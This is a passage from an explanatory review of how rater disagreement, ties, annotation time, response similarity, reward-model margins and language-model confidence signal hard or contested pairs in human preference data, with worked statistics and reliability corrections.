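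One explanation is that the random errors in a rater's impressions, described earlier, are alike for similar responses. If a rater is impatient with long introductions and both responses have the same one, the error affects both and cancels out. When the errors have a correlation of c, the spread of their difference is multiplied by √(1 − c). A correlation of 0.47 multiplies the spread by 0.73, which has the same effect as multiplying the score gap by 1.37.

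Ratings in PRISM provide some evidence for shared errors. After Bakshi and colleagues removed each model's average rating, the correlation between one person's ratings of two responses was 0.50 when the responses came from versions of the same model and 0.14 when they came from unrelated models. However, only two pairs of models in PRISM were versions of each other.

If two voters compare responses from unrelated models, and 35% of votes are ties and 70% of the rest favor A, the voters choose opposite responses 18% of the time. For two versions of one model with the same score gap, ties rise to 44% and A's share of the other votes rises to 76%, so the voters choose opposite responses only 11% of the time. Pairs from versions of one model therefore look harder to judge if ties count as a sign of difficulty, but easier if only opposite choices count.

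The Arena results are averages for pairs of models, so they don't show that any particular pair of similar responses is more likely to tie. Each prompt gets only one vote, so nobody can check whether a second voter would agree. Bakshi and colleagues did not relate similarity to annotation time, and they could not fully separate similarity from other things that related models share, such as being strong on the same prompts.

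The researchers found the opposite pattern for individual summaries in the 2020 data. Among pairs of summaries written by models, the factor fell by about 7% for each standard deviation of similarity in meaning, so choices between similar summaries were less consistent than the score gap implied. Raters also reported less confidence in comparisons between two samples from one model than the quality gap predicted. Bakshi and colleagues consider their test on these data inconclusive, partly because the results changed when they analyzed subsets. Still, because the direction can reverse, it is risky to apply the Arena finding to other preference data.

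MultiPref would allow a better test. It pairs six models in 21 combinations, including each model with itself, and has about 500 comparisons per combination. In roughly 3,000 pairs, the same model wrote both responses, and each pair has four judgments and a logged annotation time. Comparing these pairs with the rest would show whether similar responses draw more ties, more opposing votes or longer annotation times. Bakshi and colleagues used only MultiPref's pairs of different models. They found a factor of 1.47 for two sizes of one model, but with a wide interval of 0.83 to 2.37.

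### Very different responses can be hard too

Research on choice suggests that similar responses can be easier to judge. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) proposes that ease of comparison depends on the difference in value between two options divided by how different their features are. For the same difference in value, similar responses should therefore be easier to compare, because a rater has fewer advantages to weigh against one another. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) likewise describes choices as noisier when people must trade off qualities that have no common measure, such as warmth and precision.

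Making two responses more similar usually shrinks both the difference in value and the difference in features, so whether the comparison gets harder depends on which shrinks faster. Suppose two responses differ by 1 in value and 2 in features, a ratio of 0.5. If a revision reduces the value difference to 0.1 and the feature difference to 1, the ratio falls to 0.1 and the comparison becomes harder. If it instead reduces the value difference to 0.9 and the feature difference to 0.5, the ratio rises to 1.8 and the comparison becomes easier. In this theory, the proofs with different signs are extremely easy to compare, but only for raters who notice the sign.

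When two responses are very different, raters can disagree because their tastes differ, as in the disputes over length and format that Zhang and colleagues cataloged. The table uses invented figures to illustrate this.

| Pair | Votes for A / tie / B | Two raters give the same answer | Two raters choose opposite responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 25% / 60% / 15% | 45% | 8% |
| Moderately different, A better | 75% / 15% / 10% | 60% | 15% |
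| Very different, tastes split | 50% / 5% / 45% | 46% | 45% |

Agreement is lowest when responses are very similar or very different and highest in between, so a rank correlation between similarity and agreement could be close to zero even though the two are strongly related. Counting opposite choices separately from ties would show how the two extremes differ. There is a hint of the same pattern in the Arena data, where similar models tied more often and votes were less decisive when two models' responses differed a lot in length (a factor of 0.92 per standard deviation).

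## Do models find the same pairs hard as people do?

Like response similarity, a model's signs of difficulty are available before anyone judges a pair. A reward model learns from thousands of human choices, so its scores might show which new pairs people would find hard. The evidence suggests that models identify many close pairs but mostly miss contested ones, unless their training includes information about how raters differed.

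### Five estimates of difficulty

| Estimate | How to compute it | Sign of a hard pair |
|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | Subtract one response's score from the other's | A margin near 0 |
| Ensemble spread | Train several reward models and compare their margins or their choices | Margins that vary widely, or a split choice |
| Predicted variance | Train one reward model to output an average score and a variance for each response | A large variance compared with the gap between the averages |
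| Judge's stated confidence | Ask a language model which response is better and how sure it is | Low confidence |
| Disagreement between models | Give the same item to different models and compare their answers | Different answers |

Suppose five reward models give a pair margins of 1.2, 0.9, 1.4, −0.1 and 1.1. Four of the five prefer response A, the average margin is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.53. Members of an ensemble often differ only in their random starting values or the samples of data they were trained on. Their spread then reflects how strongly the training data determines the preference, which is not the same as how much people disagree. If every member was trained on majority votes, all five could favor the majority's response by a wide margin on a contested pair.

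### Large margins on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward margins are smaller on pairs that divide raters. For each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they trained two Bradley–Terry reward models from Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained one on only the majority's choice for each pair, and the other on every rater's answer as a separate example, so a 3–1 vote for A became three examples for A and one for B.

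They then ran the models on pairs held out from training. They planned to use 500 pairs per dataset, but the HelpSteer2 results cover 576. For each pair, they recorded the probability the model gave to the response it preferred. This probability is always at least 0.5, and it measures how decisive the model is, not whether it is right.

The table shows the average probability for each kind of pair, with the equivalent margin, ln(p / (1 − p)), in brackets. For example, a probability of 0.786 gives a margin of ln(0.786 / 0.214) = 1.30. These margins are approximate, because converting an average probability gives a slightly smaller number than averaging the margins.

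| Raters' votes | MultiPref pairs | Majority labels | All labels | HelpSteer2 pairs | Majority labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 127 | 0.786 (1.30) | 0.669 (0.70) | 298 | 0.751 (1.10) | 0.718 (0.93) |
| Most called a tie | 141 | 0.663 (0.68) | 0.580 (0.32) | 117 | 0.673 (0.72) | 0.631 (0.54) |
| Diverging | 178 | 0.798 (1.37) | 0.663 (0.68) | 147 | 0.722 (0.95) | 0.678 (0.74) |
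| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 74 | 0.820 (1.52) | 0.690 (0.80) | 69 | 0.731 (1.00) | 0.694 (0.82) |

The margin is smaller on close pairs. On MultiPref, the margin of the model trained on majority labels was about half as large on tied pairs as on agreed ones, 0.68 against 1.30. A probability of 0.663 is not necessarily high for a tie, because the measure ignores which response the model preferred. Even a model whose margins on tied pairs were scattered evenly around 0 would average above 0.5.

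The model's margins were largest on contested pairs, the 74 MultiPref pairs where some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. Even the pairs on which raters agreed had smaller margins. A developer who picked the pairs with the smallest margins to find hard ones would tend to find close pairs and miss contested ones. Dropping small-margin pairs from the training data would likewise leave most of the contested pairs in.

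Training on all labels cut the model's margins on MultiPref by about half, but contested pairs still had larger margins (0.80) than agreed ones (0.70). Margins also aren't directly comparable between models, since a margin of about 0.7 was typical of an agreed pair for one of these models and of a tied pair for the other.

The pattern is weaker on HelpSteer2, where the margins on contested pairs fell between those on tied and agreed pairs. However, Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict the raters' helpfulness scores directly, and it behaved much like the MultiPref models. When it was trained on aggregated scores, the average gap between its predicted scores for the two responses was 0.83 on contested pairs, 0.81 on agreed pairs and 0.41 on tied pairs.

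One likely reason is that reward models learn which features raters usually reward, such as detail or tidy formatting. Contested pairs often differ a lot in these features, as the two answers about a necklace did. A large difference in length can produce a large gap in scores even when half of the raters want the short answer. Training on all labels would not remove this effect if raters favor the same feature in most other pairs. The researchers did not test this explanation, but measuring how much of the score gap can be predicted from length and formatting would be one way to check it.

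Language models that act as judges have a similar weakness, in that they name a winner about as often when raters disagree as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues used a prompt developed for Chatbot Arena to have a judge compare each pair of responses, and counted how often it named a winner instead of a tie. On MultiPref, it named a winner on 73% of agreed pairs, 43% of tied pairs and 76% of contested pairs. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 65%, 52% and 65%. When MultiPref raters disagreed about whether the model should comply with a potentially harmful request, the judge favored the response that complied 68% of the time and the one that refused 18% of the time.

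### Predicting the spread of opinion

A standard reward model gives each response a single number, so it cannot distinguish a close pair from a contested one. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between two responses' rewards also has a distribution, and the researchers divided its range into intervals, one for each answer a rater could give. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 as a significant preference for A. The cutoffs for B are the same with negative signs.

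The table shows what three invented pairs would look like under this model.

| Pair | Mean difference | Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference | Significant preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0 | 0.4 | 79% | 11% for each response | Almost none |
| Contested | 0 | 2 | 20% | 17% for each response | 23% for each response |
| Agreed | 2 | 0.4 | Almost none | 11% for A | 89% for A |

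The close and contested pairs both have a mean difference of 0, so a margin would treat them alike, but the standard deviation separates them. The researchers trained the model to predict the shares of raters who chose a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. They then scored each held-out pair as |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), choosing the weight λ on a separate set of 500 pairs. A low score, which comes from a small difference in means or large standard deviations, suggests a contested pair.

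The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each model identified contested pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model's score ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more likely to be contested than a randomly chosen pair from the comparison group. For example, two contested pairs and three agreed pairs give six combinations of one contested and one agreed pair. If the score ranks the contested pair as more likely to be contested in five of the six, AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. For standard reward models, the researchers treated a smaller margin as a sign of a contested pair.

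| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, from choices alone | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, from ties and strength as well | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
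| Share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Standard reward models did no better than guessing at identifying contested pairs. With about 70 such pairs in each test set, AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so values such as 0.458 are compatible with 0.5. The best distributional model on each dataset improved AUROC by 0.16 over the standard models. That gain is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. On HelpSteer2, it came from a model that predicted how many raters would give each score, while the mean-and-variance model gained only about 0.1.

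An AUROC of 0.615 is still a weak signal for individual pairs. If the scores followed normal distributions and we flagged the 15% of MultiPref test pairs ranked most likely to be contested, about 24% of the flagged pairs would be contested, compared with 15% of pairs picked at random. The labels are also noisy, so the maximum AUROC is below 1. In the invented example, four raters would cast significant votes on both sides of the contested pair only 37% of the time, so some pairs that would divide a larger group end up in the comparison group.

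On MultiPref, the mean-and-variance model predicted raters' choices correctly 66.4% of the time and the standard model 66.3%, although only one of them had any ability to find contested pairs. Comparing accuracy alone would miss this difference.

Zhang and colleagues also used the score-distribution model on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They ranked the prompts by how divisive it predicted the answers from five leading language models would be, and read the top 50. For 21 of these prompts, the answers differed in whether they complied, and 8 prompts were underspecified. This is encouraging, but they labeled only the top 50, so it is unclear how much rarer such prompts are among the rest.

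### Why choices alone don't reveal the spread

The model that learned from choices alone was worse at finding contested pairs than the one that also learned from ties and strength, clearly so on MultiPref and barely on HelpSteer2. Several things differed between the two, but there is a mathematical reason to expect a gap. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, consider models in which the probability of preferring response 1 is

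P = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Here r and s are the mean and standard deviation of a response's reward, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If r₁ = 1, r₂ = 0, s₁ = 0.6 and s₂ = 0.8, then P = Φ(1/1) = 84%. Multiplying all four values by ten leaves P unchanged, so choice data cannot show which set of values is correct.

Fang and colleagues state this result for one multiplier applied to the whole dataset, which would not matter much for finding contested pairs because their order would stay the same. But the result also holds if the multiplier differs from prompt to prompt, since raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a prompt whose responses have a small gap and a narrow spread from one whose responses have a large gap and a wide spread. Ties and strength ratings help because they attach a size to the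 gap. In the model from Zhang and colleagues, the fixed cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.5 rule out multiplying everything by ten, since that would turn most slight preferences into significant ones.

Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with two extra labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. This is much like grading it bad, normal or good. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the low threshold and a 16% chance of passing the high one, its average quality must be 0 and its standard deviation 1. If a second response has chances of 69% and 31%, its average is still 0 but its standard deviation is 2, so it is more often bad or good than the first. The two thresholds give two equations, which the researchers prove are enough to determine both the average and the standard deviation.

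The main model is trained on the share of raters who preferred each response, which rewards it for reproducing split votes. Fang and colleagues report that it consistently beat other methods on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two further datasets, both as a reward model and when they used it for training or for selecting responses. Those results show that the extra labels are useful, but they are weaker evidence that the model predicts high variance where people disagree. More direct evidence comes from a simulation with known variances, in which the method recovered both the averages and the variances.

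Real preference datasets rarely have quality grades, so the researchers derived these extra labels from the scores of another reward model or of language model judges. A single machine score per response doesn't capture disagreement between people, and the variance the model learns from it probably partly reflects how hard that score is to predict from the text. Having several people grade each response would fix this, but it would bring back the cost the method is meant to avoid.

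### Matching the share of raters

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call an ensemble of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that prefer a response equals the share of raters who prefer it. If models with 60% of the weight favor A and 75% of raters do, the squared error for that pair is (0.60 − 0.75)² = 0.0225. The overall error is the average over pairs.

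A small ensemble can be enough in principle. If we could draw k people at random and copy each one's preferences exactly, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward models, that bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove a result of this form and show that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general. In practice, they add reward models one at a time, training each on the remaining error.

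The ensembles had lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function. This benchmark is less demanding than it sounds, because a single function that always ranks one response above the other can only predict that 0% or 100% of raters will prefer response A. Its squared error on an evenly split pair is 0.25, whereas a Bradley–Terry model with a margin of 0 would predict 50% and have no error. Comparing the ensembles with the probabilities from a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares would be a harder test.

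Four votes give only a rough estimate of the vote share, so even a perfect ensemble would have an average measured squared error of 0.5 × 0.5 / 4 = 0.0625 on evenly split pairs. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the error measured on a finite dataset is biased. Comparisons between ensembles on the same pairs are still fair because the sampling noise adds the same amount to each one's expected error.

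Pairwise calibration measures how many raters would choose each response, but not why. Half of the ensemble would prefer A on both a close pair and a contested pair. The members' margins should be near 0 on the close pair, and large with opposite signs on the contested pair. The size of these margins could help separate the two cases, but calibration depends only on which response each member ranks higher.

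### When judges say they are sure

A language model judge can state its confidence without special training. A pair that a model flags isn't necessarily hard for people, which was also true of the pairs flagged by the judges that Chang and colleagues used for filtering. A study of stories asked both people and a judge how confident they were.

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, showed annotators a reference story and two candidates, all written for the same prompt, and asked which candidate's narrative was closer to the reference. People wrote some of the stories and language models wrote the rest. Two annotators, one in India and one in Nigeria, judged each of 100 sets and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. OpenAI's GPT-5 did the same task. The two annotators chose the same candidate on 86 sets. GPT-5 matched 81% of the individual human answers.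 Its high-confidence answers were usually right, and its other answers were right less often.

| GPT-5's confidence | Sets | Human answers that GPT-5 matched |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69 | 128 of 138 (93%) |
| 2 to 4 | 31 | 34 of 62 (55%) |

The second row follows from the overall match rate. With two candidates, 55% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The 14 sets on which the annotators disagreed cannot account for most of the errors, because GPT-5 had to match exactly one of the two answers on each. On the 86 sets where the annotators agreed, GPT-5 chose their answer 74 times.

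It is less clear whether GPT-5 reported low confidence on the same stories as the annotators. When it reported a confidence of 5, it matched 97.0% of the answers people gave with a confidence of 5 and 94.6% of those with a 4, but far fewer of those with low confidence. (The lowest figure, 66.7%, is listed for answers with a confidence of 1, although D K and Hatzel also report that nobody ever chose 1.) This suggests that GPT-5 sometimes reported high confidence where people did not. When GPT-5 reported a 4, it agreed with confident annotators no more often than chance. Those annotators did not find the stories hard, so GPT-5's lower confidence seems to reflect its own limits. However, at most 62 answers are spread over all the combinations below 5, so any one of these figures could be off by a lot.

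The scales also mixed confidence with the size of the difference. The instructions told annotators to choose 4 or 5 if one story was "clearly and distinctly more similar," and GPT-5's prompt reserved 5 for a winner that was "explicitly and concretely more similar." Someone who was certain of a small difference had no good way to report it. The question was which story was more similar, not which was better, so differences in taste probably mattered less than they do for preference pairs.

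### When models from different companies disagree

Comparing several models avoids relying on one model's account of its own confidence. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used this approach to label what tutors do in transcripts of mathematics lessons. There were 30 possible labels, including one for none of the listed actions. The researchers measured disagreement by normalized vote entropy:

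D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

Here p_c is the share of models that chose label c, and n is the number of models. With three models, D is 0 if all agree, 0.58 if two agree and 1 if all three differ. For a preference pair with only two possible answers, the sum cannot exceed 1, so six models split 3–3 would have a D of only 0.39.

In the first of two analyses, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 825 statements by tutors, for which two education experts had agreed on the correct labels. The models' majority vote was less accurate when the models disagreed more. Part of the drop follows from arithmetic, because when three models give three different labels, at most one can be right, so a random pick among them is correct at most a third of the time.

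The second analysis avoids this problem by measuring disagreement and accuracy on different data. He et al. had six models from six companies label 6,595 statements, then sorted the 30 labels into three groups by how much the models disagreed when using them. They then tested the models on another 4,032 statements that the experts had labeled. They measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when fewer uses of a label are wrong and when the models miss fewer statements that should have it.

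| Group of labels | Test statements | F1 with the original instructions | F1 with revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | 1,141 | 0.295 | 0.568 |
| Medium disagreement | 740 | 0.546 | 0.595 |
| Low disagreement | 2,151 | 0.660 | 0.727 |

Disagreement on one set of statements therefore predicted which labels the models would get wrong on another. To produce the revised instructions, the experts labeled 120 statements on which the models had disagreed and explained their choices, and a language model used their answers to rewrite the definitions. F1 nearly doubled for the high-disagreement labels and rose by 0.067 for the low-disagreement ones, which suggests that vague definitions had caused much of the difficulty. Clearer instructions might reduce disagreement on preference pairs too, for example by specifying how much detail a response should have. Raters would then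 apply the same standard even if their own preferences differed.

He et al. found that labels varied much more between models from different companies than between models from the same company. Prompting models to imitate particular experts, using the experts' own writing, also produced little variation. So an ensemble of closely related models could agree on an item only because its members make the same mistakes.

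Both analyses compared the models with labels the experts had settled on through discussion, so they show where models fail but not where experts hesitated. The experts had first labeled the statements separately, and checking whether they disagreed on the same ones as the models would show whether both find the same statements hard. For preference pairs, models from different companies may also share the habits of the judge in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. If they all favor the response that complies, they will agree with one another on a pair that splits human raters evenly.

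## How strongly do the signals agree when measured on the same pairs?

If two signals pick out the same hard pairs, developers can use whichever is cheaper to collect. Checking this requires several signals for each pair, which few datasets record. MultiPref includes votes, stated preference strength and annotation times. *Whose Gold?* notes that HelpSteer2 originally came with aggregated scores and no record of who gave them, so raters could not be compared until Zhang and colleagues released the individual ratings.

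The fullest comparison comes from a different task, judging how well students had explained their math. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) compared rater disagreement, annotation time and language model confidence on the same items.

### Signal against signal

In the table, a positive number means that two signals tend to mark the same items as hard. For example, the 0.08 for time and disagreement means that raters took slightly longer on pairs they disagreed about. A dash means that none of the studies described so far gives a coefficient for that combination, although other work may have measured it.

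| | Disagreement | Stated strength | Stated confidence | Annotation time | Response similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated strength | – | | | | |
| Stated confidence | 0.09 (Estonian texts), 0.18 (agent transcripts) | 0.50 to 0.64 (emotion in sentences) | | | |
| Annotation time | 0.08 (MultiPref), 0.32 (math assessment) | – | – | | |
| Response similarity | – | – | – | – | |
| Reward margin | AUROC 0.46 (MultiPref), 0.48 (HelpSteer2) | – | – | – | – |
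| Language model's confidence | 0.19 to 0.35 (math assessment) | – | – | 0.18 to 0.43 (math assessment) | – |

The MultiPref figure for time comes from Kaufmann and colleagues, and the math-assessment figures come from Burleigh. Gailit and colleagues measured the Estonian texts, Troiano and colleagues the emotion ratings, and Zhang and colleagues the reward margins. For the reward margins, an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figure for agent transcripts is calculated from counts that Chang and colleagues report, and is the correlation between whether both raters were certain and whether they chose the same session.

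Only six of the 20 combinations have a figure, and only three of those six include any data on preference pairs. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because only some are rank correlations and the number of raters varies. The similarity row is empty because the link Bakshi and colleagues found between similar wording and ties concerns pairs of models, not individual pairs of responses.

The highest correlations are between strength and confidence, but these are probably too high. The same student reported both within seconds, so a passing mood or a misread sentence would affect both answers.

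*CMI-RewardBench* (2026) could be used to compare listening time with confidence. It contains 4,027 comparisons of model-generated music clips. Listeners chose the better clip and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the software logged how long they played each clip. The researchers report only that listening time had a correlation of 0.28 with clip length. They conclude that listeners spent more effort on harder samples, but they did not check this against confidence or agreement. Clip length leaves over 90% of the variation in listening time unexplained, and some of that could come from differences between listeners. The confidence ratings would be hard to interpret anyway, because the instructions defined confidence about musical quality as the perceived "quality gap" between the clips, which is closer to stated strength of preference.

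### Training a reward model on each signal

Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref using one signal at a time, rather than correlating the signals with one another. A signal that carries information about preference strength should produce a better reward model than random numbers do.

ResponseRank sorts preference pairs from the strongest preference to the weakest according to the signal. For annotation time, the fastest judgment goes first. The method then adds an artificial last item, the anchor, whose score is always 0. Each pair's score s is its reward margin, which is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. Training raises the probability of the sorted order under the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings. This model picks items one by one, each with probability proportional to e^s among the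 items that remain.

Suppose a rater judged one pair in 20 seconds and another in 60, and the reward model currently gives them margins of 2 and 1. The probability of the order "fast pair, slow pair, anchor" is

e² / (e² + e¹ + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + 1) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49

If the rater had instead been faster on the pair with the smaller margin, the resulting order would have a probability of only 0.22, and training would push the two margins to swap order. The anchor keeps the margins positive, so the model also learns which response was chosen. With only one pair in the ranking, the formula becomes e^s / (e^s + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry probability.

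The method compares values of a signal only within groups where they should mean the same thing. The researchers ranked times within judgments by the same rater on texts of similar length, stated strengths within judgments by the same rater, and agreement scores across all raters. They removed pairs with long responses, leaving 9,846, and set aside 2,000 of these for testing. For each training pair, they drew one of the four judgments at random, to imitate ordinary preference data, and dropped it if it was a tie. The table gives average scores over 30 runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

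| Signal used to rank the pairs | RewardBench 2 | Original RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry baseline) | 52.6 ± 1.0 | 78.4 ± 0.9 |
| Agreement among four raters | 55.6 ± 0.9 | 80.0 ± 0.7 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 ± 1.2 | 79.2 ± 0.8 |
| Annotation time | 47.2 ± 2.0 | 74.0 ± 1.9 |
| Random order | 47.7 ± 1.7 | 76.3 ± 1.1 |

Only agreement gave a clear gain. The 0.6-point gain from stated strength was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Annotation time and the random order both scored about 5 points below the baseline, because forcing the margins into a meaningless order damages the reward model.

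On held-out MultiPref pairs, by contrast, the random order beat the baseline, with 72.2% accuracy against 70.9%. The baseline also improved to 74.2% when trained for two passes through the data instead of three. Some of ResponseRank's advantage on these pairs therefore comes from preventing overfitting, regardless of which signal it uses. RewardBench 2 is a better test of the signals because a random order doesn't help there.

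### Is the comparison fair to the other signals?

The agreement score has two advantages over the other signals. It combines several votes, and it already includes stated strength, since a clear vote counts twice as much as a slight one. It would therefore correlate with strength even if raters had nothing in common. If four raters voted at random, with 26% ties and the other votes split evenly between clear and slight, the strength of one rater's preference would still have a correlation of about 0.14 with the agreement score. A positive correlation would not prove that the two are separate signs of difficulty. This overlap probably doesn't explain the gain in training, though. Kaufmann and colleagues tried counting a slight vote as 0.25 or 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the results barely changed, so most of the gain seems to come from the number of votes.

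The other advantage is the number of votes, but it requires many more judgments. The researchers report that agreement matched the baseline's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needs four judgments, so the total is about 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 times the baseline's.

Their results at smaller training sizes allow a comparison at a roughly equal number of judgments, since collecting four votes on a quarter of the pairs takes as many judgments as collecting one vote on all of them. The baseline scored 52.6 on RewardBench 2 with all of the pairs. With agreement scores, the model scored 37.7 on 20% of the pairs and 41.2 on 30%. These results suggest that a developer with a fixed number of judgments should collect more pairs instead of more votes per pair. The comparison somewhat understates the value of agreement scores, because the smaller training sets also meant fewer training steps,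 and the researchers used the extra votes only to rank the pairs, not to correct which response was labeled as preferred.

A fair comparison would use the same four raters for every signal. The researchers could rank pairs by the average of the four stated strengths, and separately by the average of the four times after adjusting for each rater's speed. If time still did no better than a random order, the reason would be that time is a poor signal, rather than noise in a single measurement.

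### Time, disagreement and model confidence in math assessment

Burleigh's data come from Khan Academy, an education nonprofit. High-school students solved a math problem and then discussed it with a chatbot, which might ask whether another student's first step made sense. Expert raters read the conversation and decided whether the student had met a criterion, such as showing that they understood a particular concept. The study used 1,200 conversations about four problems, judged on seven criteria, for a total of 2,100 decisions. Three raters made each decision, and they were unanimous on 1,887 (90%) and split on 213 (10%).

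The median raw time was 4.1 seconds, but the longest was over 24 hours, and individual raters' medians ranged from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds. Burleigh capped each rater's times at that rater's 95th percentile to limit the effect of breaks. He then subtracted the rater's average and divided by the rater's standard deviation to remove differences in speed between people. Finally, he took the median of the three adjusted times for each decision.

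Raters took longer on the decisions that divided them, by an average of 0.93 standard deviations, and the correlation between time and disagreement was 0.32. The relationship is stronger than a correlation of 0.32 would usually indicate, because decisions were either split or unanimous and few were split. Even if raters had split on exactly the slowest 10% of decisions, the correlation would have been only 0.59, assuming normally distributed times.

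Burleigh also had three small language models judge the same decisions and give the probability, from 0 to 100, that their judgment was correct. All three gave lower probabilities when the human raters disagreed or were slow.

| Model | Average confidence, raters unanimous | Average confidence, raters split | Difference in standard deviations | Rank correlation with raters' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
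| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 1.16 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.824 | 0.769 | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

The correlation with disagreement, calculated from the averages and overall variance of each model's confidence, is about 0.35 for Claude Haiku, 0.22 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.19 for Gemini Flash-Lite. The models rank in the same order on every measure, including how well each one's confidence separated its own right answers from its wrong ones, where AUROC was 0.857, 0.757 and 0.678 respectively. Gemini's result is weak partly because it used only three different confidence values, all near 100%.

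These are the best results in the table, and they suggest that difficulty can affect both raters and models. But they concern rubric decisions, not preference pairs. A criterion defines what counts as a correct answer, so taste matters less and contested items should be rare. All seven criteria had a κ of at least 0.71, compared with 0.27 for MultiPref. The short decision times also matter, because a four-second decision leaves little time for reading.

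The correlations may also reflect differences between the seven criteria. If one criterion were vaguely defined, raters would tend to judge it slowly and disagree, and the models would tend to be less confident, even if all the conversations were equally hard to judge. Agreement did vary between criteria, with κ from 0.71 to 0.91. Computing the correlations separately for each criterion would show how much of the correlation remains without these differences. Burleigh points out that long conversations could have a similar effect, because they take longer to judge and may also lower a model's confidence.

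### Noise lowers every correlation

Low correlations between signals don't prove that they measure different things. Suppose that each recorded value is the sum of a true value and a random error, and that the errors in two signals are independent. The errors don't make the signals rise and fall together, but they do make each signal vary more, which dilutes the correlation. The result is

r_observed = r_true × √(rel_x × rel_y)

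where rel_x and rel_y are the reliabilities of the two signals, meaning the share of each signal's variation that would recur if someone measured it again. Suppose agreement has a reliability of 0.5 and annotation time has a reliability of 0.2. These values are illustrative, but plausible for four votes and a single time. Then a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.5 × √0.1 = 0.16. Even if the true correlation were perfect, the observed one would be only 0.32. The table gives this ceiling for several reliabilities.

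| Reliability of one signal | Other signal 0.2 | Other signal 0.5 | Other signal 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

If the reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.2, the true correlation between time and disagreement in MultiPref would be 0.25, close to the 0.20 estimated earlier.

The formula fails if the errors are related. If a tired rater takes longer and also votes carelessly, time and disagreement will correlate even on easy pairs. Strength and confidence ratings given by the same person at the same moment probably share errors as well.

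Reliability also depends on which pairs are in the dataset. If a signal has a reliability of 0.5, its true values and its errors have equal variance. If removing the hardest and easiest pairs halved the variance of the true values, reliability would fall to 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33, even if the raters were just as careful. Hwang and colleagues warn that agreement between raters also depends on which systems are compared. A reliability measured on one dataset may therefore not hold for another.

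### Estimating reliability by splitting the raters

Researchers can estimate a signal's reliability by dividing the raters of each pair into two halves, computing the signal separately for each half, and correlating the results. The correlation describes only half of the raters, so the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts it to the full number:

reliability with k times as many raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

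Here r is the reliability of the smaller group. With two halves, k is 2.

The four raters in MultiPref divide naturally into two experts and two crowdworkers. According to *Whose Gold?*, the two experts disagree on 50.1% of pairs. Suppose the crowdworkers disagree equally often. If the two groups' disagreements were independent, both groups would be divided on about 25% of pairs. If the real overlap were 30%, the correlation between expert disagreement and crowdworker disagreement would be (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.2, and the reliability of disagreement among all four raters would be 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.33.

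Four raters can be split into two pairs in three ways, one that separates experts from crowdworkers and two that mix them. Averaging the correlation over all three splits would give a steadier estimate. If the correlation is clearly lower when experts and crowdworkers are separated than when they are mixed, the two groups probably find different comparisons hard.

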